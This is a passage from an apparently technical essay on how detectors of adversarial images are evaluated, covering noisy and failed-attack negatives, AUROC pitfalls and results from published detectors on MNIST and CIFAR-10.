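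This aim is hard to meet because intent isn't visible in an image. Compression and camera noise also change pixels, without any intent to harm. A detector of attempts can at best recognise changes that look like the output of attack software, and it will miss an attacker whose changes look different.

Other operators mainly need to know whether to act on the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input. If the classifier has recognised the scene correctly despite tampering, turning back wastes the flight. But misclassifying an unaltered input could be as dangerous as a successful attack.

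This aim is hard to achieve. With only two classes, a perfect detector of wrong answers would give a perfect classifier, since one could reverse every answer it flagged. With more classes, the detector wouldn't supply the right answer, but it would still have to identify exactly which of the classifier's answers were wrong. *Learning to Verify* notes that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

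The results of Xu and colleagues show how far one detector's performance depends on the aim. Their method, feature squeezing, simplifies an image by smoothing it or reducing its number of colours, and raises an alarm if the classifier's output probabilities change too much. They reported successful and failed attacks separately:

| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
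|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

Flagging only 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10 is a poor result for an operator who wants to catch attempts. For an operator who cares only about wrong answers, those flags are false alarms, and they occur at more than four times the rate for clean images. The percentages for failed attacks are rough because most attacks succeeded, leaving few failures to test.

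Xu and colleagues reasonably left failed attacks out of their AUROC because it was "not clear" what the correct output should be. Reporting the two rates separately lets each operator decide whether a detector should flag failed attacks, a choice that a single AUROC would have hidden. An operator who wants to detect both altered and misclassified inputs could also run a separate detector for each.

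### Hard cases

The same image can be a successful attack on one classifier and a failed attack on another. Steinberg and Munro tested their attacked images on 1,024 other classifiers with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. FGSM had fooled the original target on 78.87% of the images, but it fooled the others on only 38.31% on average. For BIM, the figure fell from 99.39% to 58.91%.

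"Successful" thus describes an image together with a particular classifier. If an operator replaces the classifier, some labels change even though the images haven't. A detector that receives only the pixels can't adjust, because its output for an image is the same whichever classifier is in use. "Altered" doesn't depend on the classifier, which may be one reason researchers find it convenient.

The same numbers limit what Steinberg and Munro's detectors could have learned from their inputs, which came from the 1,024 other classifiers and never from the one under attack. On average, each of these classifiers was still right on about 62% of the FGSM images, so for most of the positives, the network supplying the input had made no mistake to detect.

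Some attacks lower the classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose a system accepts an answer only when its probability is above 0.9, and otherwise sends the image to a person. An attack that lowers the probability of the correct digit from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't cause a misclassification, but it does change what the system does. An attacker could use this to swamp the people who check the images. In such a system, it makes more sense to define success by the system's final decision than by the classifier's top answer.

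A targeted attack aims to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, but the classifier may choose a different wrong class instead. For example, an attacker may want a 3 to be classified as an 8, but the classifier calls it a 5. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure when measuring attack strength, and *Learning to Verify* keeps only attacks that reach their target. The classifier's answer is still wrong, however, so a researcher who collects failed attacks as negatives should compare that answer with the correct label, and not only with the attacker's target. Otherwise the detector learns to pass some misclassified images.

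Finally, random noise sometimes causes a mistake. Monteiro and colleagues treated this as an attack. They increased noise or blur until the classifier erred, then labelled the result positive. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared change needed with noise was about 150 times that needed with their iterative version of FGSM. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) instead separates images by what altered them. Its detector, trained on photographs of faces, puts images with either of two kinds of random noise in different groups from those altered by FGSM or DeepFool. That grouping suits an operator looking for attackers, since nobody attacked the noisy images, but an operator who needs a correct answer would want an alarm for any of these images that the classifier gets wrong.

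## Noisy images as negatives

The border rule got a perfect AUROC because every negative in its test was an unaltered image. As the simplest remedy, researchers add random noise about as large as the attack's perturbation to some of the clean images and label the results "not attacked". A detector that flags every altered image will also flag these noisy negatives, so its AUROC will drop.

### Where the control came from

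Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, asked whether a detector could distinguish attacked images from both noisy and clean ones. Classifiers usually handle random noise well, so there is no reason to flag a noisy image. They pointed out that nobody yet knew how the detector trained by Metzen and colleagues responded to noise.

Their own detector takes two measurements from the target classifier. For the density measurement, it compares the image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the class the classifier chose. For the uncertainty measurement, it runs the classifier 50 times with a different random set of units switched off each time, and records how much the outputs vary. A logistic regression then weights the two measurements and combines them into one score.

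The way they matched the noise depended on the attack:

- FGSM and BIM change nearly every pixel. For these attacks, they added Gaussian noise to every pixel and scaled it so that its average L2 norm equalled the attack's.
- JSMA and the L0 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack push a limited number of pixels to black or white. Here they counted the pixels that the attack had changed and set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to the minimum or maximum value.

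When the test negatives included both clean and noisy images, the AUROC over all attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The training set for the logistic regression contained clean and attacked images but no noisy ones, so training did not penalise the model for flagging noise.

Comparing individual images shows how much of the signal came from altering the image at all. On MNIST, the classifier was more uncertain about the FGSM image than about its clean original in 92.2% of cases, but more uncertain about it than about the noisy version in only 79.5%, so noise of that size evidently raises uncertainty too. For the version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes, the figures were 99.2% and 99.5%, so its effect on uncertainty had little to do with the size of the change.

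Noise can also cause misclassification, however. The SVHN classifier was right on 92.2% of normal images but only 79.2% of noisy ones, so many of the noisy negatives were both altered and misclassified. Chen and colleagues gave such images the opposite label when they trained *AdvCheck*. If the detector is meant to catch wrong answers, a researcher should run the classifier on each noisy image and keep as negatives only those it still gets right. This matters less on MNIST, where accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 97.2%.

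### The border rule with noisy negatives

Using noisy images as negatives exposes the flaw in the border rule, which flags an image when the average brightness of its 65 normally black pixels is too high. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes each pixel by 0.1 before clipping, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same mean squared size.

Clipping at black removes the negative half of the noise, which raises the background's average brightness to 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.040, compared with 0.050 for an attack with balanced signs. This average varies between noisy images with a standard deviation of about 0.007, so about 2% of them would fall below the earlier threshold of 0.025 and not be flagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 flags these images too, and still flags no clean images.

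| Images | Number | Correct output | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | pass | 0 |
| Noisy | 1,000 | pass | 1,000 |
| Attacked | 1,000 | flag | 1,000 |

The rule now flags 1,000 of 2,000 negatives, a false positive rate of 50%. Its AUROC as a yes/no rule falls from 1 to (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

The size of the drop depends on the share of negatives that are noisy. If that share is q, a rule that flags all altered images and no clean ones has an AUROC of 1 − q/2. If one in ten negatives is noisy, the rule still scores 0.95. With equal numbers of clean and noisy negatives, it scores 0.75, so a detector has to exceed 0.75 to show that it can distinguish attacks from noise.

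More generally, an AUROC over mixed negatives is the average of the AUROC against clean images and the AUROC against noisy ones, weighted by each group's share of the negatives. With equal shares, a mixed score of 0.82 could mean 0.82 against both, or 1 against clean images and 0.64 against noisy ones. In the second case, the detector would mostly be detecting whether an image had been altered.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

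In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) moved the noisy images into the training set. Their detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance.

The idea comes from volume. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. For data, the number of neighbours takes the place of volume. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point is within distance r of x. The LID of x at distance r is

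LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID of x is the limit of this as r shrinks to 0. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, then F′(r) is m/r times F(r), and the formula gives m. Data spread evenly over a flat sheet would therefore have an LID of 2, even if the sheet sat in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

In practice F is unknown, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours:

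LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

The sum runs from i = 1 to k. With k = 4, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. In a space of many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its edge, so the nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away.

Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have a high LID. Natural images occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and an attack can push an image out of that region in any direction. The attacked image's neighbours then come from several classes' regions and span more dimensions. Ma and colleagues construct an example to show that density can miss this difference. Two points have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their 50 neighbours, but their estimated LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36.

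They build the training set in batches of 100 images that the classifier gets right:

1. Attack every image in the batch, which gives 100 attacked copies.
2. Add random noise to every image, of the same magnitude as the perturbation in its attacked counterpart, which gives 100 noisy copies.
3. At every layer of the classifier, estimate the LID of all 300 images from their distances to the clean images in the batch. They used 20 neighbours on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 on SVHN.
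4. Label the attacked images positive and the clean and noisy ones negative, then train a logistic regression with one LID value per layer as its inputs.

They included the noisy class because a network should be robust to random noise, so a detector should not treat a noisy input as an attack. They matched the noise to each attack as Feinman and colleagues did, using Gaussian noise for most attacks and setting randomly chosen pixels to extreme values for JSMA. Step 4 does not check whether the attack worked, so failed attacks also counted as positives. On MNIST, the classifier still gave the right answer for 10% to 11% of the attacked images under four of the five attacks.

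The test set had equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Average L2 size | AUROC, density and uncertainty | AUROC, LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 2.74 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 0.48 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 3.39 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 3.64 | 0.889 | 0.959 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.37 | 0.938 | 0.989 |

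The LID detector's 0.824 for the fast gradient attack is less impressive than it looks, because it is only 0.074 above the reference point of 0.75. Its 0.989 for the Carlini and Wagner attack cannot come from flagging alterations in general, because a detector that did so would also flag the noisy images.

Noise matched to a very small attack is itself very small, which qualifies that conclusion. An L2 distance of 0.37 spread over 3,072 numbers is about 0.007 per number, or 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. In a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Ma and colleagues found that the LID scores of clean and noisy images were so similar that their curves overlapped. Many detectors would probably give similar scores to clean images and images with noise this faint. The control is a much harder test for the fast gradient attack, whose matched noise is about seven times larger.

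LID performs worse than newer detectors, although Ma and colleagues found that training it on one attack helped it detect others. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, LID reached an AUROC of 0.736 for FGSM and 0.563 for AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The paper's own detector scored above 0.99 on both.

### Detectors that compare the image with the answer

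Some detectors don't flag noisy images as attacks, even when their training included no noisy negatives, because they check for a conflict between the image and the classifier's answer. Noise that doesn't change the answer creates no such conflict.

*When Not to Classify* describes one of these. Its detector models how each class's activations are distributed on unattacked images. If an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the image's activations should resemble those of 8s less, and those of 3s more, than is usual for an image labelled 8. The detector's score measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the two classes differ from those implied by the activations.

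Because MNIST is so clean, the researchers added Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the attack's perturbation. For JSMA, they added it to a random set of pixels, as many as the attack had changed. They left CIFAR-10 alone because its photographs are already noisy. For FGSM on MNIST, they compared three conditions:

| Condition | Kernel version of the new detector | Density detector of Feinman and colleagues |
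|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Noise in training and test images | 0.905 | 0.875 |
| Noise in test images only, alongside clean ones | 0.920 | 0.783 |

In the second condition, the classifier was retrained on noisy images and attacked again. In the third, the classifier and both detectors were trained without noisy images, and the negatives were a mix of clean and noisy test images. Without noise, the density detector slightly outperformed the other detector. With noise it had not been trained on, its score fell almost to 0.75, the score of a rule that flags every altered image.

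If the third condition had equal numbers of clean and noisy negatives, and the density detector still scored 0.975 against the clean ones, the averaging rule implies that its AUROC against the noisy ones was only about 0.59. The same calculation gives about 0.87 for the new detector. A test without noisy images would have ranked the two detectors the wrong way round for anyone whose images might be noisy.

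Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, look for the same kind of conflict by reconstructing the image. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it as an example of a given class. At test time, they give it the class that the classifier predicted. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the autoencoder rebuilds the image as a dog, and the result differs greatly from the input. A noisy image of a cat that the classifier still labels correctly is rebuilt with little change.

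They report noise separately instead of mixing it with the clean images. The ideal AUROC for noisy images against clean ones is 0.5, meaning that the detector treats them alike. On MNIST, they compared their detector with three others based on image-generating or image-reconstructing networks:

| | Noise (0.5 is ideal) | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PuVAE | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
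| Defense-GAN | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Kalaria and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The noise figure is not enough to judge a detector, because one that misses attacks may easily ignore noise too, as Defense-GAN shows. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PuVAE, which was designed to clean images, not to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new detector also ignored noise, with an AUROC of 0.514, but its AUROC for PGD was only 0.78.

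Kalaria and colleagues used noise that was smaller than their attacks. They drew each pixel's noise uniformly from −ε to ε, so most pixels moved by less than ε. The root mean square of the noise is ε/√3, or about 0.058 for the ε of 0.1 they used on MNIST. Their FGSM attack moved every pixel by 0.15 before clipping, about 2.6 times as much. On CIFAR-10, noise and attack had the same ε of 8/255, but the noise was still only 58% as large by this measure. Giving noise and attack the same ε is therefore a weaker control than giving them the same L2 norm.

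### Noise and the alarm threshold

Yun and colleagues train their detector without attacked images and set its threshold on unattacked ones. They train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and treat large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. They also measure how unstable the classifier's answer is when they transform the image slightly.

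They were motivated by comparing attacks with noise and other harmless changes. They paired each clean image with an altered copy and measured how much the difference between the two grew from one layer to the next. This growth exceeded a reference bound at some layer in 3.57% of pairs on average for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and in 87.51% for attacks. They had estimated the bound from harmless changes, which partly explains why so few of those pairs exceeded it. The gap is still large, but the comparison needs the clean original, which a detector in use doesn't have.

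To set the threshold, they score a separate set of unattacked images and use one of the higher scores. With 5,000 images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st lowest score. On another 5,000 unattacked images, the false positive rate was 5.58%. The method guarantees the target rate on average only if future unattacked images resemble those used to set the threshold.

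When the unattacked images changed severely, the old threshold flagged too many of them. Resetting it with images from the new source brought the share flagged back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases tested. An AUROC might not have revealed the problem. Operators who expect noisy cameras therefore need noisy images to set the threshold, even if the detector is never trained on them as labelled negatives. However, a higher threshold may let more attacks through.

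### Same size, different pattern

Noise that matches the attack's size still differs from it in other ways that a detector can use. In the MNIST border, for example, FGSM with ε = 0.1 leaves every background pixel at either 0 or exactly 0.1. Gaussian noise of the same L2 size produces a range of values, and the brightest of the 65 background pixels averages about 0.23.

A new rule flags an image if its brightest background pixel is above 0 but no higher than 0.1. With balanced signs, it flags practically every attacked image. It never flags a clean image, whose brightest background pixel is 0. It flags a noisy image only if all 65 noise values are at or below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.841⁶⁵, or about 1 in 75,000. The AUROC is back to 1, and the rule still doesn't use the target classifier.

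The original border average still partly separates attacked images from noisy ones. Its mean is 0.050 for attacked images and 0.040 for noisy ones, and a randomly chosen attacked image has a brighter border than a randomly chosen noisy one about 86% of the time. Using the border average as a score, instead of a yes/no rule with a low threshold, gives an AUROC of about 0.93 on the same 3,000 images.

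A better imitation of FGSM would move each pixel up or down by exactly 0.1, choosing the direction at random with equal probability. This noise has the same maximum, L2 norm and set of pixel changes as FGSM, so neither rule separates the two. They can differ only in how the signs are arranged. Random signs at neighbouring pixels agree half the time on average, whereas an attack takes its signs from the classifier's gradient, which may have some spatial structure. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 pairs of adjacent pixels, so with random signs the share of pairs that agree has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. An attack whose neighbouring signs agreed 55% of the time would be nearly four standard deviations from chance. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so many of these signs remain visible after clipping.

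Real attacks also leave patterns that noise does not reproduce, even when it is matched to the attack. In *When Not to Classify*, one of the baselines against JSMA counts an MNIST image's white pixels and compares the count with the normal count for a digit class. The count contains no information about whether the classifier made a mistake, yet the baseline's AUROC was 0.947 without noise and still 0.906 with noise matched in mean, variance and number of pixels. One likely reason is that JSMA turns dark pixels fully white, while noise at random positions produces a mixture of values and sometimes lands on strokes that are already white.

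Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately built a detector on such patterns. They split each image into components that differ in how finely they vary and where in the image they are strongest, then train a simple classifier on them. They conjecture that natural images concentrate their energy in components that vary slowly across the image, and that attacks don't follow the same distribution because the usual attack methods don't control it.

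They expected false alarms on harmless noise and compression, so they added such images to the training set with the same label as clean ones. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Harmless images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 99.99% | 96.55% | 90.95% |
| With Gaussian noise | 98.95% | 93.38% | 88.59% |
| With black and white specks | 99.93% | 91.44% | 87.62% |
| With compression | 96.40% | 98.99% | 93.67% |

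The drops in accuracy are mostly small, but they don't fully reflect the increase in false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the published precision and recall imply that black and white specks raised the false positive rate from about 6% to 16%.

The detector of Wang and colleagues receives only the image, not the target classifier's activations or prediction, so it must separate noise from attacks by differences in how they change the image. Part of the difference could be size, since they don't report matching the noise to the attacks in size, but the rest would be the pattern that attack software leaves behind.

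Using noisy images as negatives discourages a detector from flagging every altered image, but the detector can still learn to flag every image altered by an attack algorithm. That rule helps to catch attempted attacks, but it is another shortcut when the goal is to catch wrong answers. Failed attacks resemble successful ones more closely than noisy images do, because they come from the same algorithm.

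## Why failed attacks are used as negatives, and what they leave unfixed

The argument for using failed attacks as negatives has four steps:

1. Failed and successful attacks come from the same algorithm, so they carry the same incidental traces, such as a brightened border.
2. A trace that is equally common in two classes cannot separate them.
3. A detector that must flag successes and pass failures therefore has to use something that differs between them.
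4. What differs is whatever makes an input fool the target classifier.

If all four steps held, this training would make artefacts useless to the detector. One step, that a shared trace can't separate two classes, is true by definition. The others depend on how researchers collect the failed attacks and how many they have.

### The border rule with failed attacks as negatives

Suppose an attack alters copies of 1,000 clean MNIST digits and fools the classifier on 700 of the copies. The border rule flags all 1,000 attacked copies and none of the clean digits.

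| Treatment of the 300 failures | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as positives | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Discarded | 700 of 700 | 0 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Kept as negatives | 700 of 700 | 300 of 1,300 | 0.885 |

When the failed attacks are counted as negatives along with the clean images, the rule's false positive rate is 23%. If the 700 successes are compared with only the 300 failures, the rule flags every image and its AUROC is 0.5, as expected. But most of the negatives are clean images, which the border separates perfectly from the successes, so the pooled AUROC is 0.885, the weighted average of 1 against the clean images and 0.5 against the failures.

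A stronger attack makes the flaw almost invisible. If 99% of attacks succeed, there are only ten failures among 1,010 negatives, and the rule's AUROC is 0.995. For equal numbers of clean and attacked images and a success rate s, the rule scores

AUROC = (3 − s) / (2(2 − s))

This stays above 0.75 even if the attack almost always fails.

The benefit of learning a better rule shrinks in the same way. Suppose the detector outputs a probability, and its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. If it uses only the border, it minimises its loss by giving every attacked image a probability equal to the success rate. Its average loss over the 2,000 images is then 0.31 when 70% of attacks succeed and 0.028 when 99% do. Replacing the shortcut with a perfect rule would therefore reduce the loss by about an eleventh as much in the second case.

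A detector trained with failed attacks as negatives can still rely on the shortcut and make some errors, especially if the real difference between successful and failed attacks is hard to learn. It probably is hard, because the detector has to recognise when the classifier's answer is wrong, and the classifier failed to do that with the same image.

Strong attacks also leave too few failures for a reliable test. Xu and colleagues used 1,100 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier still got 25 of them right. They used a random half of their data to choose the threshold, so their detection rate for failed CIFAR-10 attacks comes from roughly a dozen images.

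An attack that succeeds 99% of the time has to run on 30,000 images to produce 300 failures. Giving each failure more weight takes less compute. If ten failures counted as much as 1,000 clean images, the border rule's AUROC would drop to 0.75, but a neural network could memorise those ten failures.

Weakening the attack produces more failures but makes the successes less informative. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Their own attack, designed with full knowledge of the detector, defeated it completely, and they warned that weak attacks give a biased view of a defence.

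### Counting failures as attacks, or discarding them

In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) had to deal with many failed attacks because their classifier was hard to attack. The classifier compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, each linked to a picture made by an image-generating network. Their detector compares the input with the picture for the most active prototype and flags the input if the two seem to show different classes. A failed attack should still activate a prototype of the correct class, so the detector should not flag it.

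They trained the detector in two ways. Strategy 1, which they describe as common practice, used equal numbers of clean images and attacked copies, and labelled every copy as an attack even if it had failed. Strategy 2 kept only the successful attacks. Neither strategy used failures as negatives in the sense of inputs to pass. (Nakka and Salzmann call the attacked images negatives and the clean ones positives.)

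They discarded the failed attacks as noise in the training data. A failed attack typically activates a prototype similar to the input, so labelling it as an attack trains the detector to treat a matching pair as a mismatch.

The table gives their MNIST results for attacks aimed directly at the prototype classifier. The third column is calculated from the success rates, as explained below.

| Attack | Success rate | Calculated AUROC for a perfect detector of successes | AUROC, Strategy 1 | AUROC, Strategy 2 |
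|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.23% | 0.70 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 23.96% | 0.62 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 23.96% | 0.62 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.9% | 0.52 | 0.509 | 1.000 |

Nakka and Salzmann attribute the 0.509 to the attack's low success rate, which left Strategy 1 with very few training samples. That can't be the whole explanation, because Strategy 2 had no more successes to learn from and scored 1.000. Unlike Strategy 2, Strategy 1 was trained on about 961 failures labelled as attacks for every 39 successes.

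The test set may also have contributed. Nakka and Salzmann don't state whether it included failures labelled as attacks. Suppose it did under Strategy 1. A perfect detector of successes would score the failures like clean images, so it would win every comparison involving a success and tie, on average, in the rest. With a success rate s, its AUROC would be

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

For the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST, this calculation gives 0.52, close to the reported 0.509. Two other detectors in the same experiment, LID and one based on density and uncertainty, scored 0.518 and 0.502. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded on 66.78% of images, which gives a calculated score of 0.83. This is close to the reported 0.840 under Strategy 1, but the reported score under Strategy 2 was 0.980. On SVHN, the calculated score is 0.93, a looser match for the reported 0.965 under both strategies.

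If the test set included the failed attacks, a perfect detector of successful attacks would have scored 0.70 on FGSM, but the reported score was 1.00. In that case, the detector must have ranked practically every failed attack above every clean image, which suggests that it was detecting the perturbation, even though it was designed to detect a mismatch with the predicted class.

This is an inference from the published figures, and Nakka and Salzmann don't draw it. If the test set held only successful attacks, the 1.00 measures how well the detector told those attacks from clean images, not how it handled failed ones. The same is true of the perfect scores under Strategy 2 if its test set also left out failed attacks.

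### Failures with different traces

The 0.509 may also reflect how little the failed attacks changed the images. In the MNIST experiment, Nakka and Salzmann report an average L2 change of 0.04 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 8.01 for FGSM. The Carlini and Wagner attack always succeeded against an ordinary classifier, where its average change was 1.55.

The attack code probably returned the original image when it found no solution. If so, an average size of 0.04 over all images means an average of about 1.0 over the 3.9% that succeeded, which is plausible. These failures would have no brightened border, so using them as negatives would only add more clean images, and the border rule could score perfectly again.

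The version of BIM that stops at the first error has the opposite problem, because its failures go through every step while its successes stop early. Against the ordinary MNIST classifier, which it always fooled, this version changed images by 2.67 on average, and the version with a fixed number of steps changed them by 6.73. Against the prototype classifier, where about three-quarters of attacks failed, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.30 and 3.45, presumably because most images went through all the steps in both versions. A detector trained on such data could learn to flag slightly altered images and pass heavily altered ones.

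The assumption of equal traces fits FGSM much better. FGSM moves each pixel by the same ε whether or not the attack works, except where the pixel is clipped or its gradient is zero. Iterative attacks that always run for the full number of steps should come close to meeting the assumption.

Even then, the researcher has to keep the budget constant, because attacks succeed more often with a larger one. *MEAD* (2022), which evaluates detectors by running several attacks on each image, reports this for PGD on MNIST. The budget there is a limit on the L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all pixels. With the most effective loss function in the paper, PGD succeeded on 2% of images at a budget of 5, 9% at 10, 31% at 15 and 58% at 20.

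Suppose a researcher pools 1,000 attacked images from each budget, giving 1,000 successes and 3,000 failures. The largest budget accounts for 58% of the successes but only 14% of the failures. If the attack always uses its whole budget, ranking the images by perturbation size separates successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.82. Larger perturbations usually brighten the border more, so a detector could still use border brightness as a graded score to help separate the two groups.

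Pooling attack methods has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues ran ten attacks on 100 MNIST digits each, counting different choices of target class as different attacks. Their accuracy figures imply that 130 of the 1,000 attempts failed, because the classifier still got those images right. JSMA produced 67 of the failures, FGSM 54 and BIM nine. The six versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack never failed and accounted for 600 of the 870 successes. A rule that recognised only the output of that attack would flag 69% of the successes and none of the failures, for an AUROC of 0.845.

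A researcher can remove both shortcuts by using equal numbers of successes and failures from each combination of attack and budget, so that recognising the combination doesn't help the detector. However, attacks with no failures have to be left out of this comparison, and those are the attacks that matter most.

### Some images are easier to attack

Failed and successful attacks can also differ in the original images they start from. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured how easy an image is to attack by the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. They trained small networks to predict this from clean CIFAR images, using the internal representations of three classifiers, and then tested the predictions on a fourth. The predictions were better than those based on a classifier's confidence. Different attacks ranked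 the images by difficulty in almost the same order, so switching attacks would leave mostly the same images among the failures.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found large differences between source images on ImageNet. They started with 19,025 images that seven classifiers all got right, then applied random noise and contrast changes of up to 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. This changed at least one classifier's answer for 9,615 of the images, about half. Attacks that started from these "fragile" images were much more likely to carry over from one classifier to another. The experiment tested attacks made on one classifier and tried on another, so the effect may be weaker when attackers have direct access to their target.

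For example, suppose half of the 1,000 attacked digits are 1s and half are 0s, and the attack succeeds on 90% of the 1s but only 50% of the 0s. That again gives 700 successes and 300 failures. A detector could give clean images the lowest score, altered 0s a middle score and altered 1s the highest. Its AUROC for successes against failures would be 0.74, and its pooled AUROC would rise from the border rule's 0.885 to 0.94. This would look like progress, but the score would have risen because the detector used a second shortcut, which digit the image shows, in addition to the border.

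In this example, the digit is a useful clue only because 1s are easier to attack than 0s. An attacker with a larger budget might fool the classifier on nearly every 0, and the detector would still give those images a lower score than altered 1s.

One remedy is to pair a successful attack with a failed one on the same original image, using the same budget for both. If the budgets differ, a detector can tell the two apart by the size of the perturbation. PGD can produce matched pairs because it starts from a random point. Near the smallest budget that works, it may succeed from one starting point and fail from another, which gives two altered copies of the same digit made with the same budget and algorithm.

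Detectors that take the target classifier's activations as input allow a stricter match between positives and negatives. The same attacked image can fool one classifier and not another, so it can serve as a positive with the first classifier's activations and as a negative with the second's. No pattern in the pixels can separate the two examples. The training set would also need images that fool the second classifier but not the first, or the detector could learn to recognise which classifier produced the activations.

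### Successes that barely succeed

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier often gives its wrong answer with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured an average confidence of 73% for successful DeepFool attacks and about 40% for successful JSMA attacks, compared with 92% for clean images. A detector could easily catch many of these attacks by flagging low confidence, so Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence mistakes where they could.

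Using failed attacks as negatives only partly discourages a detector from flagging images just because the classifier's confidence is low. An attack that lowers the probability of the correct digit from 0.99 to 0.52 has failed, but such a detector will wrongly flag the image. If the attack lowers the probability only to 0.98, the detector will correctly pass the image. Low confidence can therefore still separate successful attacks from many failed ones.

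Low confidence is a better clue than a bright border because it comes from the classifier's response and indicates that the classifier is close to a mistake. But an attack can succeed without lowering confidence. On MNIST, the BIM attack of Xu and colleagues produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 99.62%, slightly above the 99.39% for clean images. A detector that had learned to look for low confidence would miss these attacks.

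Some attacks let the researcher choose how far past the decision boundary to push an image. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a setting for the margin by which the wrong class must beat the others, and Ozbulak and colleagues set it to 20. Using only confident successes would create another shortcut, since the detector could flag altered images when the classifier's confidence is high and pass them when it is low. The successes and the failures both need to cover a range of confidence.

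### A failed attack is still hostile

Labelling a failed attack "not attacked" trains the detector not to flag someone who is trying to break the system, which is a drawback for an operator who wants early warning.

Suppose an attacker submits one variant after another, each with a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, and the detector catches 90% of successes. On average, the attacker makes 990 failed attempts before the first success that the detector misses. A detector that also flagged failures could raise hundreds of alarms in that time, while one that ignored them would raise about nine, all for successes it caught. Nine alarms may be enough warning for an operator who can block the sender, but not if the attacker uses a new account each time or if a single early success does the damage.

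The objection is about how to use the detector's output, and it doesn't require merging failed attacks with successful ones. A detector could have three outputs: clean, failed attack and successful attack. Training would still penalise it for confusing successes with failures, and the operator could decide whether a failed attack should raise an alarm. This design wouldn't solve the problem of having too few failures.

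### Relabelling failures with their original class

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a detector that treats failed attacks as ordinary members of their original class. Their network maps each image to a point in a space where each class has a fixed centre. It assigns the image to the class with the nearest centre and flags the image if its distance from that centre is above a threshold. They set each class's threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of that class's clean images.

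Training repeats two phases:

1. Attack the current network with a version of PGD that moves each image's point towards the centre of a wrong class. On MNIST, the attack used 40 steps and a budget of 0.3.
2. Give successful attacks a new label, "adversarial", with its own centre, and give failed attacks the label of the original digit. Then update the network so that all images, including the clean ones, move closer to the centres for their labels.

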